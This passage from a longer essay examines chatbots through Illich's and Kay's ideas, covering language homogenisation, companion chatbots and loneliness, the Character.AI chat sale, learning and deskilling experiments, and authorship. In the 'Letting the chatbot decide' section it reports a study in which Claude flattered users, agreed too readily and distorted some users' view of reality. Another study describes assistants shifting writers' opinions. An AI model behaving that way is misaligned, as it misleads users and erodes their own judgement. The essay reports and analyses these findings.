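The choir's secretary gave her agent its task in an ordinary sentence. Anybody who can write or speak can use a computer this way, so conversation meets Illich's condition of easy use better than menus or command languages do. But a sentence typed to a chatbot serves several purposes at once. Suppose a man types, "Help me tell my brother I'm sorry about the wedding." He is instructing the program and giving it words that may end up in his letter. He is also confiding a family quarrel, much as he might to a friend, to something that will answer kindly.

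Older software kept commands, writing and personal conversation separate. Someone using a word processor gave commands through the menus, wrote a letter on the page, and confided in another person, if anyone.

### Kay's case for artificial languages

In his 1977 article, Kay described the computer as an active medium that can answer queries and even hold a two-way conversation, unlike paint on canvas, which cannot change at the viewer's wish. He thought conversation in ordinary language was many years away, so he wanted people to converse with the machine in artificial languages simple enough for non-experts to learn.

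Kay also had a reason that didn't depend on how capable the machines were. He thought the structure of a language makes some ideas easier to think about than others. Mathematical notation began as shorthand for things that were clumsy to say in words. Mathematicians then found that the form of an expression helped them work with its meaning, and eventually they invented notation for ideas that ordinary language had never contained, such as continuous rates and limits. Kay expected programming languages to affect their users just as strongly. He worried that a child's first one could leave an impression for years and make other ways of seeing a problem frustrating.

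People can talk to a chatbot without learning a new notation, so by Kay's standard they miss something. The chatbot can still teach them one. A borrower who asks why a loan costs so much can get the formula for compound interest, with an explanation of each symbol and as many examples as they like. But most people will probably just ask for the monthly payment.

### The loudspeaker on Brač

Illich worried about what computers would do to ordinary language. He explained why in Tokyo on 21 March 1982, at a symposium on "the computer-managed society". *CoEvolution Quarterly*, a magazine from the makers of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, published the talk in 1983 as *Silence is a Commons*.

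In 1926, when Illich was a month old, his family took him to the Dalmatian island of Brač so his grandfather could bless him. The same boat brought the island's first loudspeaker. Until that day, he told his audience, the men and women of Brač had spoken with more or less equally powerful voices. From then on, access to the microphone determined whose voice carried.

Illich used the story to explain the difference between a commons and a resource. A commons is a part of the environment that people may, by custom, use in different ways to support their households. An oak might give shade to a shepherd, acorns to the neighbours' pigs and firewood to the village widows. A resource is scarce and serves production. Illich had seen streets change from commons to resource in Mexico City, where people in the old quarters sold vegetables, held meetings and drove donkeys on the road, while roads in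 the new districts were reserved for traffic.

His argument about speech has four steps:

1. In a quiet place anyone can make themselves heard without equipment.
2. A machine that amplifies some voices uses up the quiet, so other people need a machine too.
3. Whoever controls the machines then decides who can speak, and society needs police to protect what has become a scarce resource.
4. Computers could do the same to language and thought, and make people dependent on machines "for speaking and for thinking", as they already were for moving.

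The first three steps describe something like a radical monopoly, with loudspeakers in place of cars. Illich probably exaggerated how equal the voices on Brač had been, since a priest in a pulpit reached more people than a widow at her door. The fourth step is a prediction, and he gave no example of a computer that had had this effect.

Illich's comparison of computers to loudspeakers doesn't fit chatbots well, because a chatbot answers one person at a time and drowns out nobody. It also helps people who write badly, or in a second language, to produce a letter as polished as anyone else's, so it may give people a more equal voice. Illich also complained that electronic devices forced people to communicate on the machine's terms. That criticism was fair in 1982, when users had to type exact commands, but current chatbots can interpret slang, misspellings and half-finished thoughts.

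Two parts of his worry remain. The first is that if employers came to expect a chatbot's polish in every job application, people who wrote their own would be at a disadvantage, like speakers without a microphone. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The second is that hundreds of millions of people now get answers from a few companies' models. Although the answers differ, they share a style and often a point of view. Researchers have begun to measure how much of that style and point of view people pick up.

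### Words, essays and opinions

Chatbots overuse certain words, among them "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a research review, the use of these words in some 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. One analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT, based on an estimate of how often people would have used the words without it. The review also cites evidence that people copy a conversation partner's vocabulary more strongly when they believe the partner is a computer.

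The effect is weaker in unscripted speech than in writing. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate rise in the use of most words it associated with AI. It could not prove that chatbots caused the rise, because there is no comparable world without them, and some of the words may already have been growing more common. Saying "delve" more often is harmless in itself, but it matters as a sign that people can take on a chatbot's habits without meaning to.

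Studies of essays and stories give stronger evidence, some of it from controlled experiments. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises several of these studies. Padmakumar and He found that people's argumentative essays differed less from one another when they wrote with a language model. Doshi and Hauser gave writers ideas from a model, which made their stories individually better but more alike. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models left the core content the same but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

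Opinions can shift too. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that was either positive or critical about it. The positive assistant suggested more ideas about global connections and news, while the critical one suggested more about addiction and bullying, and the topics people wrote about shifted accordingly. Participants tended to accept suggestions they agreed with. The finished text may still reflect their views fairly well if they accepted only those, but the assistant influenced which of their views they wrote down.

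Doshi and Hauser's result poses the most difficulty for Illich's conditions. Each writer used the tool freely and got a better story, so none of them had a reason to complain, but readers got less variety.

### A convivial agent for dementia care

In health care, families could suffer a similar loss. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) applies Illich's idea to AI systems that talk with patients and carers. Calvo and Peters, who design such systems, mainly argue that a tool can benefit a person while harming a relationship or a community. For example, carers may withdraw or patients may become more isolated, and a study that looks at one user at a time can miss these effects.

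They explain the attraction of agents with figures on dementia. The United Kingdom has nearly a million people with the condition, and most people with dementia would rather live at home for as long as possible. One support programme needs a case officer for every 40 patients:

1,000,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000 case officers

Calvo and Peters think this is unaffordable, even before counting the cost of doctors and nurses. An agent could do regular check-ups, give a first response to urgent needs and help families use sensors in the home.

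A nurse who visits for months may share meals and personal stories with the patient, and Calvo and Peters ask what happens to that relationship when an agent joins it. Health services often judge their performance by the number of contacts, and English community services record more than 100 million a year. If an agent called every day and the nurse visited less often, the number could rise while the patient saw fewer people.

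An agent may also take part in family decisions. When it discusses where an old person should live, its suggestions affect the relatives who would have to provide the care. Calvo and Peters also describe an adolescent who asks about reproductive rights, and argue that an agent unaware of the family's values and circumstances could easily give harmful advice. This example is weaker, because some teenagers ask a chatbot so that their family will not be involved. Illich's condition that people use a tool for a purpose they choose would protect their freedom to do so, even if the family disliked the result.

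Calvo and Peters know of no measure of conviviality in Illich's sense. As a substitute they propose self-determination theory, an account of motivation associated with the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. It holds that well-being depends on autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling capable and effective) and relatedness (feeling a meaningful connection to others). Tested questionnaires already exist for all three needs. These rely on each person's own report, as Calvo and Peters acknowledge, so they cannot detect the harm to groups that worries them most. They therefore also recommend interviewing and observing pairs, families and communities.

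Calvo and Peters praise a project that created mindfulness exercises for a voice assistant, for people with early dementia and their carers to use together. Both groups helped design the exercises. Calvo and Peters also want designers to consider whether a problem needs more people instead of more technology. India, Brazil and Peru have extended health care by training community health workers, much as Illich reported from Shanghai.

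Another weakness of the questionnaires is that somebody who gladly lets a chatbot decide everything could score high on autonomy, because the theory defines autonomy as willingness. Calvo and Peters treat willingly giving up control as compatible with autonomy, which is reasonable when someone trusts a good doctor. But Illich also cared about who determines what people want.

### Time with chatbots and time with people

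The best test of whether companion chatbots cause loneliness is an experiment that includes people who don't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants either to chat with a companion or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships, though its users reported a stronger wish to connect socially after one and two weeks. A trial of this size can miss small effects, and three weeks of assigned chatting is very different from a habit someone has chosen and kept up for years.

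Fang, Liu and colleagues, including Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents in 1997, ran a larger experiment at MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start.

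But the researchers did not assign how long each person talked to the chatbot, so people whose social lives were getting worse may have talked to it for longer. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who already used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who still used chatbots, 217 described the relationship partly as companionship in the second survey, up from 173 in the first. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being.

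The differences were small. The researchers measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people vary. Use that was one unit more intense went with 0.17 units less time in company, and each unit of company went with about 0.14 units more well-being:

0.17 × 0.14 = about 0.02

By this estimate, intense chatbot use reduces time in company, which lowers well-being by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The survey measured time in company only once, at the same time as the later chatbot use, so it cannot show which came first. People may turn to chatbots because they see few friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, although the researchers corrected for this as far as they could.

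The studies give little reason to think that a few minutes a day with a chatbot harms most people, but they don't rule out harm from heavy use, especially to people with few other relationships. Zhang and colleagues add that when someone spends an evening with an AI companion, a partner or friend may also lose company. None of the three studies surveyed those partners and friends, so the harm to groups that Calvo and Peters describe remains largely unmeasured.

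### Letting the chatbot decide

Conversation also makes it easy to ask a machine for judgements that people used to make themselves or discuss with friends. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several of them worked at Anthropic. The researchers considered a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs were false, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions did not fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment.

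A version of Claude rated the potential for disempowerment in every relevant conversation on a four-level scale. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level. The potential was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might badly distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The researchers point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

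Some users asked Claude for complete messages to romantic partners and apparently sent them word for word. Claude also supplied the emojis and told users how many hours to wait before replying. A few came back to say they regretted it, and the researchers' summaries include remarks such as "it wasn't me". Claude wrote the words in these cases, unlike the relative in Illich's example of the mails, who takes down the sender's dictation. Similarly, the man who wants to apologise to his brother can have his spelling corrected and still write his own apology, but if he sends the chatbot's words, he has automated the work.

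Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or made judgments against their own values. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversation highly. This is strong evidence against using satisfaction to judge whether a chatbot is convivial, and it fits Illich's later fear that systems would supply their users' purposes.

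Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily. In 1977 Kay noticed that people often felt a "narcissistic fascination" with their own image reflected back from the machine. His computers could not flatter anyone, but chatbots can, and companies train them partly on human ratings, which may reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

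The study covers only one company's users, and because it looks at single conversations, the researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards. A high potential for disempowerment also does not mean that harm occurred, and the researchers give the example of a patient who relies on a doctor. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was newer models, a change in who gave ratings or growing trust in the chatbot.

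### When the conversation belongs to a company

Character.AI, whose users Zhang and colleagues surveyed, lets people create characters with distinct personalities and talk to them, sometimes for months. These conversations also differ from telephone calls because the company stores every exchange on its servers, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* explains. The company faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used the service, and in 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

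The chats then became one of the assets the company was selling. In November, a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, agreed to pay $10 million for the platform. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal required a court order transferring the chats without asking users for consent again. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, adds that the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data. Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

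On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The company says that the buyer will keep the service running, that adults' chat histories will transfer so they can continue their conversations, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. The sale still needs approval from a court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

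Most adult users may well prefer the sale to losing their characters and chats in a closure. But the sale depends on a bankruptcy court and a buyer they did not choose. A bankrupt telephone company would not have had its callers' conversations to sell. Character.AI owned both the record of the conversation and the software that produced half of it. This is close to what Illich meant by turning a commons into a resource, because talk that once passed between people and disappeared now has a market price. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer avoid this problem.

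## What experiments show about skill and authorship

The transcripts that Sharma and colleagues studied record what people asked a chatbot to do, but seldom what those people could do afterwards without it. Kay's rule implies that someone who lets a computer do the work should end up less able than someone who does the same work with better materials. Researchers can check this by letting people use AI, then taking it away and testing what they can do alone. The most useful experiments give everyone the same model and vary how it helps, so that a difference in results reflects how the work was divided between person and machine.

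Tests measure skill, but Kay also cared about the pleasure and new ways of seeing things that people gain from an activity.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

The clearest comparison of two designs took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

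The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in what pupils used during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a short instruction to help the pupil solve the problem. The third had a tutor built on the same model, with longer instructions that included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The researchers also instructed this tutor to give hints but never the full answer.

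In one problem, pupils had to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil asked for the answer, the plain chatbot would usually give it. The tutor would ask what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines. With the tutor, the pupil then had to find the slope, 2/3, write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), and simplify to y = (2/3)x + 13/3.

These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions:

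| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged.

The work of revising for an exam is solving practice problems. The plain chatbot could do that work for pupils and the tutor did not, so the result fits Kay's prediction. But Kay also hoped new materials would widen what people can do, and the tutored pupils did no better in the exam than those who had only books.

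Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them. The plain chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time on these problems, so it might have done harm by teaching mistakes, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign of that. Where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, pupils got that problem wrong too, but did no worse on the matching exam problem. They also copied its arithmetic errors, which most of them could have caught. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and many seem not to have read the solutions closely enough to be misled by them.

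The pupils did not notice the effect. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

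The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the other group, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The groups differed most on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three, compared with one for those with AI. Fixing some of them required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by working through these errors, which matches the craftspeople's view that makers learn from material that resists them.

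They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the assistant check or fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
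| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so more motivated or skilled programmers may have chosen the ways associated with high scores. The groups were also tiny, and two people who scored 86 per cent are weak evidence. But those two let the model write the code and still learned. If their aim was to understand the library, the finished code was one of the materials they used to do so.

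People who typed in the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same. The effort that mattered seems to have been thinking about the code, so a design that merely slows users down would not help them.

The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents, which do not even require the user to work out a series of questions. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

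### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Larger trials show the same division. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some participants had a sidebar assistant that already held each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

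In the larger fractions experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems, and those who had never had it solved 77 per cent. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, they solved 76 and 89 per cent respectively. People who had lost the assistant also tended to skip more problems, although in the larger fractions experiment this difference could have been due to chance. The other fractions experiment found a wider gap, but the researchers had screened out weak participants in a way that probably made the group without AI look better.

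In the larger fractions experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same share as people without an assistant.

Some of this gap probably comes from the kind of person who asks for hints. Another 37 people had the assistant but said they did not use it, and they solved 89 per cent. They did much better than the people who never had an assistant, though both groups had practised without help. The most likely reason is that people who ignore an available assistant are unusually able or determined, but chance may also play a part in so small a group. All the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those may have been too easy to reveal such differences.

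In an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those allowed AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead on another test without AI, though this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

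The immediate gain is less certain than it looks because more students with AI than without it broke the rules during the first test. Excluding the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so this problem does not affect the later result.

Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Most AI users asked it to explain things, but about 9 per cent, perhaps seven students, used it only to do the work for them. Graders rated this group's essays 1.5 standard deviations above those written without AI. When the same students wrote another essay without AI a week later, their advantage was gone.

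Much of the disagreement between these results may come from the goals that researchers set for participants. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as quickly as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of what they solved. The Turkish pupils earned marks for practice problems, which gave them a reason to copy. The Middlebury students knew that their main task was to learn, and because the session had a fixed length, they could not use AI to leave early with the same reward. Kay's rule concerns the work a person is doing, and only the Middlebury students had clearly come to learn.

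Contractor and Reyes also gathered six experiments in which researchers steered some people towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. Such experiments avoid the problem that people choose their own habits. In four of them, people whom the researchers had steered towards doing the thinking themselves did better on a later test. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations in the Turkish study, when the hint-giving tutor is compared with the plain chatbot:

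(31.7 − 26.7) ÷ 27.7 = about 0.18

The standard deviation of exam scores among pupils without AI was 27.7. Requiring people to take notes produced a slightly smaller gain in the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues, and written guidance produced a slightly larger one in the experiment by Gallegos. Hou and colleagues found a gain of 0.78 from a structured sequence of prompts, but this is so far above the other results that the experiment needs repeating. The other two experiments found no gain. Bassner and colleagues detected no difference between a specially designed tutor and ordinary ChatGPT. Franco and colleagues gave students written advice, which led them to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

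The experiments moderately support Kay's prediction. People usually end up less able when a tool automates their work than when it helps them do it, but the difference is often small, and advice alone does not reliably change what people learn.

### Longer trials and trials that found gains

Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate that AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. But the studies vary widely in the tools they test and what they compare them with, and a plain chatbot that gives answers is only one of those tools.

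*StudentBench*, a trial from the second half of 2026, compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools in the United States. It reports that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. Each AI tutor had only two sets of instructions, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it.

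In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI chose which practice problem each student got next. On a written exam without AI, students who got this personalized order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those who got a fixed order. They spent no more time on lessons, and the researchers attribute the gain partly to greater engagement. This is a good example of automating the materials, because the students did the exercises themselves.

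The same paper notes that 31 of the 44 learning studies in an earlier meta-analysis lasted eight weeks or less. Longer-term evidence is scarce and mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several examples. In one, Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

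Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students for a semester and varied the AI feedback they got. Some got direct suggestions, some got questions that prompted reflection, and others got a mixture. The mixture led to the most revision, 27.5 per cent compared with 12.1 per cent for the questions alone. Many students who received only questions did not know how to act on them. More revision does not necessarily mean more learning, but the result suggests that beginners should not be left to do everything themselves.

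AI can also coach people, the role Kay gave to agents in 1989. Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practise responding to people with empathy while an AI evaluated their attempts and advised them. The participants did all the talking themselves, and they improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most of the measures.

Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions with a mathematics website, far more use than any experiment covers. They found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian's fear that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. These changes in time and scores are what one would expect if students were copying answers, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI,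 and other things in schools changed at the same time.

Teachers can also hand over their work to AI. Sungu, one of the researchers in the Turkish maths study, and colleagues later ran an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey, reported in "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to replace their own lesson plans and homework with very little input, and that the results are not good enough. If so, the automation harms some pupils who never used the tool.

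*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies in universities, found that neither study length nor model version made a significant difference to the results. This is mild evidence that newer models and longer use would not overturn the findings of short trials, but the analysis had so few long studies to compare that it could easily have missed a real difference. Fan adds that AI companies now offer learning modes that hold back answers, but found no published test, as of mid-2026, of whether people learn more with them.

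### What happened to the colonoscopists

All these experiments concern people who were still learning. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who already had a skill, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

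The researchers looked at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They counted only the 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before it arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the true fall probably lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

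If the doctors did lose some of their skill, this would be the most worrying result, because they were experienced and the loss took only months. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result. The later patients may have been healthier in ways that age and sex do not capture, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that did not adopt AI would have shown how much the rate was changing anyway.

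Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They were used to a machine pointing things out, so they may have paid less attention when it was off, and could perhaps recover quickly once they realised. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Okumura and colleagues found the opposite. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. Colonoscopists might well learn from a system that points to growths they would have overlooked. But it is too early to conclude that these systems weaken or strengthen doctors' ability to spot growths, because there is only one result in each direction and neither comes from a randomised comparison.

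### What office workers reported

For a 2025 conference paper on human-computer interaction, Lee and colleagues asked 319 people who use AI in office work to describe times they had used it. Many said they had put less effort into critical thinking. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically, while those more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. Participants also said their thinking had shifted towards checking facts, fitting the AI's output into their work and overseeing the task as a whole.

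The survey gives a good description of the shift from doing to managing, but it is weak evidence that AI makes people think less. Someone who finds a task easy may trust the AI with it and also see no reason to think hard. The survey also did not measure how the same people did the same tasks without AI.

People also often misjudge how AI affects them. The Turkish pupils were wrong about their exams. At Middlebury, students who had not used AI in the experiment guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Self-reports are sometimes right, though. Shen and Tamkin's programmers who worked without AI correctly reported that they had learned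 more.

Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) concludes that general-purpose chatbots without safeguards can harm critical thinking. Microsoft sells such chatbots, so this conclusion goes against its commercial interest. The evidence comes from studies of students, however, so it cannot show how chatbots affect an accountant who learned to check a balance sheet before AI arrived.

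### Whether the text feels like one's own

Kay's rule also suggests that people should feel less attached to a text if a model wrote it. Draxler and colleagues tested this in two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024). Participants generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text the AI had generated for them, but they often put their names to it without crediting the AI. The researchers called this discrepancy the AI ghostwriter effect.

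The more influence people had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Having the AI imitate their style made no difference. This supports the idea that guiding the work matters more to people's sense of authorship than how closely the result resembles their own writing.

Dhillon and colleagues (2024) had 131 participants write alone, with a model that suggested the next sentence, and with one that suggested the next paragraph. The paragraph suggestions improved the writing most, especially for people who did not write regularly, while the sentence suggestions made little difference to quality. The suggestions moderately reduced people's satisfaction and their sense of owning the text. A person choosing between these tools therefore faces a trade-off, and someone writing a letter of complaint may reasonably put quality first.

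In a 2025 experiment at MIT, Nataliya Kosmyna, Pattie Maes and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays, and the people without tools felt the most. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had just finished. Liu and colleagues count this among the studies limited by small samples, and it is best treated as support for the other two studies.

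None of these studies shows that people mind feeling less like the author. The man who uses a chatbot to apologise to his brother may care very much whose words he sends, but most people don't care whether they feel like the author of a parking appeal. Illich's condition is that users should be able to express their meaning through a tool, which doesn't require them to do so every time.

Automation also does not always make an activity less enjoyable. The Middlebury students with AI enjoyed their task 11 per cent more than those without it, perhaps because they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. But the essay was assigned, and few had chosen it as a pursuit. None of these studies measured what happens when people who love writing start generating their text with AI.

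### If the tool is always there

Many people would reply that losing a skill does not matter if AI is always available. Few adults regret being unable to work out a square root by hand. Tech & Learning notes that some might argue that testing pupils without AI no longer makes sense, and Maes made much the same argument about repairing her car.

The reply is right about many skills. A programmer who never learns Trio because a model handles it loses little if the programs work and Trio goes out of fashion in a few years. Tools sometimes disappear, as when Anthropic's best models were withdrawn in June, but people usually have a substitute available.

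The case for relying on a tool is weaker for skills that people need mainly when the tool fails. Bastani and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use the autopilot less, because those who had stopped practising might not cope without it. Pilots may rarely need to fly by hand, but if the autopilot fails in flight, there is no time to wait for a replacement.

People may also need skill to notice a tool's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues argue that this separates chatbots from calculators, which are nearly always right. Their figures are out of date, since GPT-4 got half of the school problems wrong and current models would get nearly all of them right. But better models do not remove the effect on learning. The assistant used by Liu and colleagues had the correct solution to every problem, and people who had relied on it still did worse. Shen and Tamkin's result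 on finding faults matters more here, because companies count on programmers to catch errors in code written by AI. If other programs become good enough to catch those errors, this reason for keeping the skill will weaken too.

The best reason to keep learning some skills that machines can replace is that people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that fractions seem like something to leave to a calculator, but a pupil who never grasps them will struggle with algebra. The pupil can still get the answer to any particular algebra problem with a tool, but may not understand it well enough to use it or to ask a better question. So it would be a mistake to treat a child and an engineer alike, even if both use the same tool to avoid the same sum.

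Illich would have objected to the word "always". A hospital whose doctors find fewer cancers without their software cannot easily stop using it, even if its maker raises the price or changes the product. If the software finds more cancers than doctors did alone, patients may still be better off, and a hospital could sensibly accept the dependence. This would be safer if its doctors regularly examined some patients with the software off, so that the hospital knew what it could still do without it.

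## What the principle would require of an AI system

Designers of AI systems could turn Illich's conditions and Kay's advice into checkable rules. For example, a hospital can turn a general worry about dependence into such a rule by regularly having its doctors work with the software off. Neither Illich nor Kay wrote requirements for a program that answers in sentences, so several items in the list below are inferences from their writing.

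### Seven requirements

| Requirement | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which part the person wants to do | Inferred from Kay's rule | Make the same request for two people with different aims, and see whether the help differs |
| Return parts the person can edit, not only a finished whole | Kay's own software, such as the editable score | Change one part by hand and see whether the rest still works |
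| Show the choices made on the person's behalf | Kay, who wanted agents to explain themselves | Ask users what the system chose for them, and compare their answers with the record |
| Leave the person able to continue without the system | Inferred from Kay's warning about crutches | Take the system away and test the person |
| Do not prompt more use | Illich, who wanted people to use a tool as seldom as they like | Count the offers and reminders that nobody requested |
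| Let people leave with their work | Inferred from Illich's condition about obligation | Move the work to a rival product and carry on |
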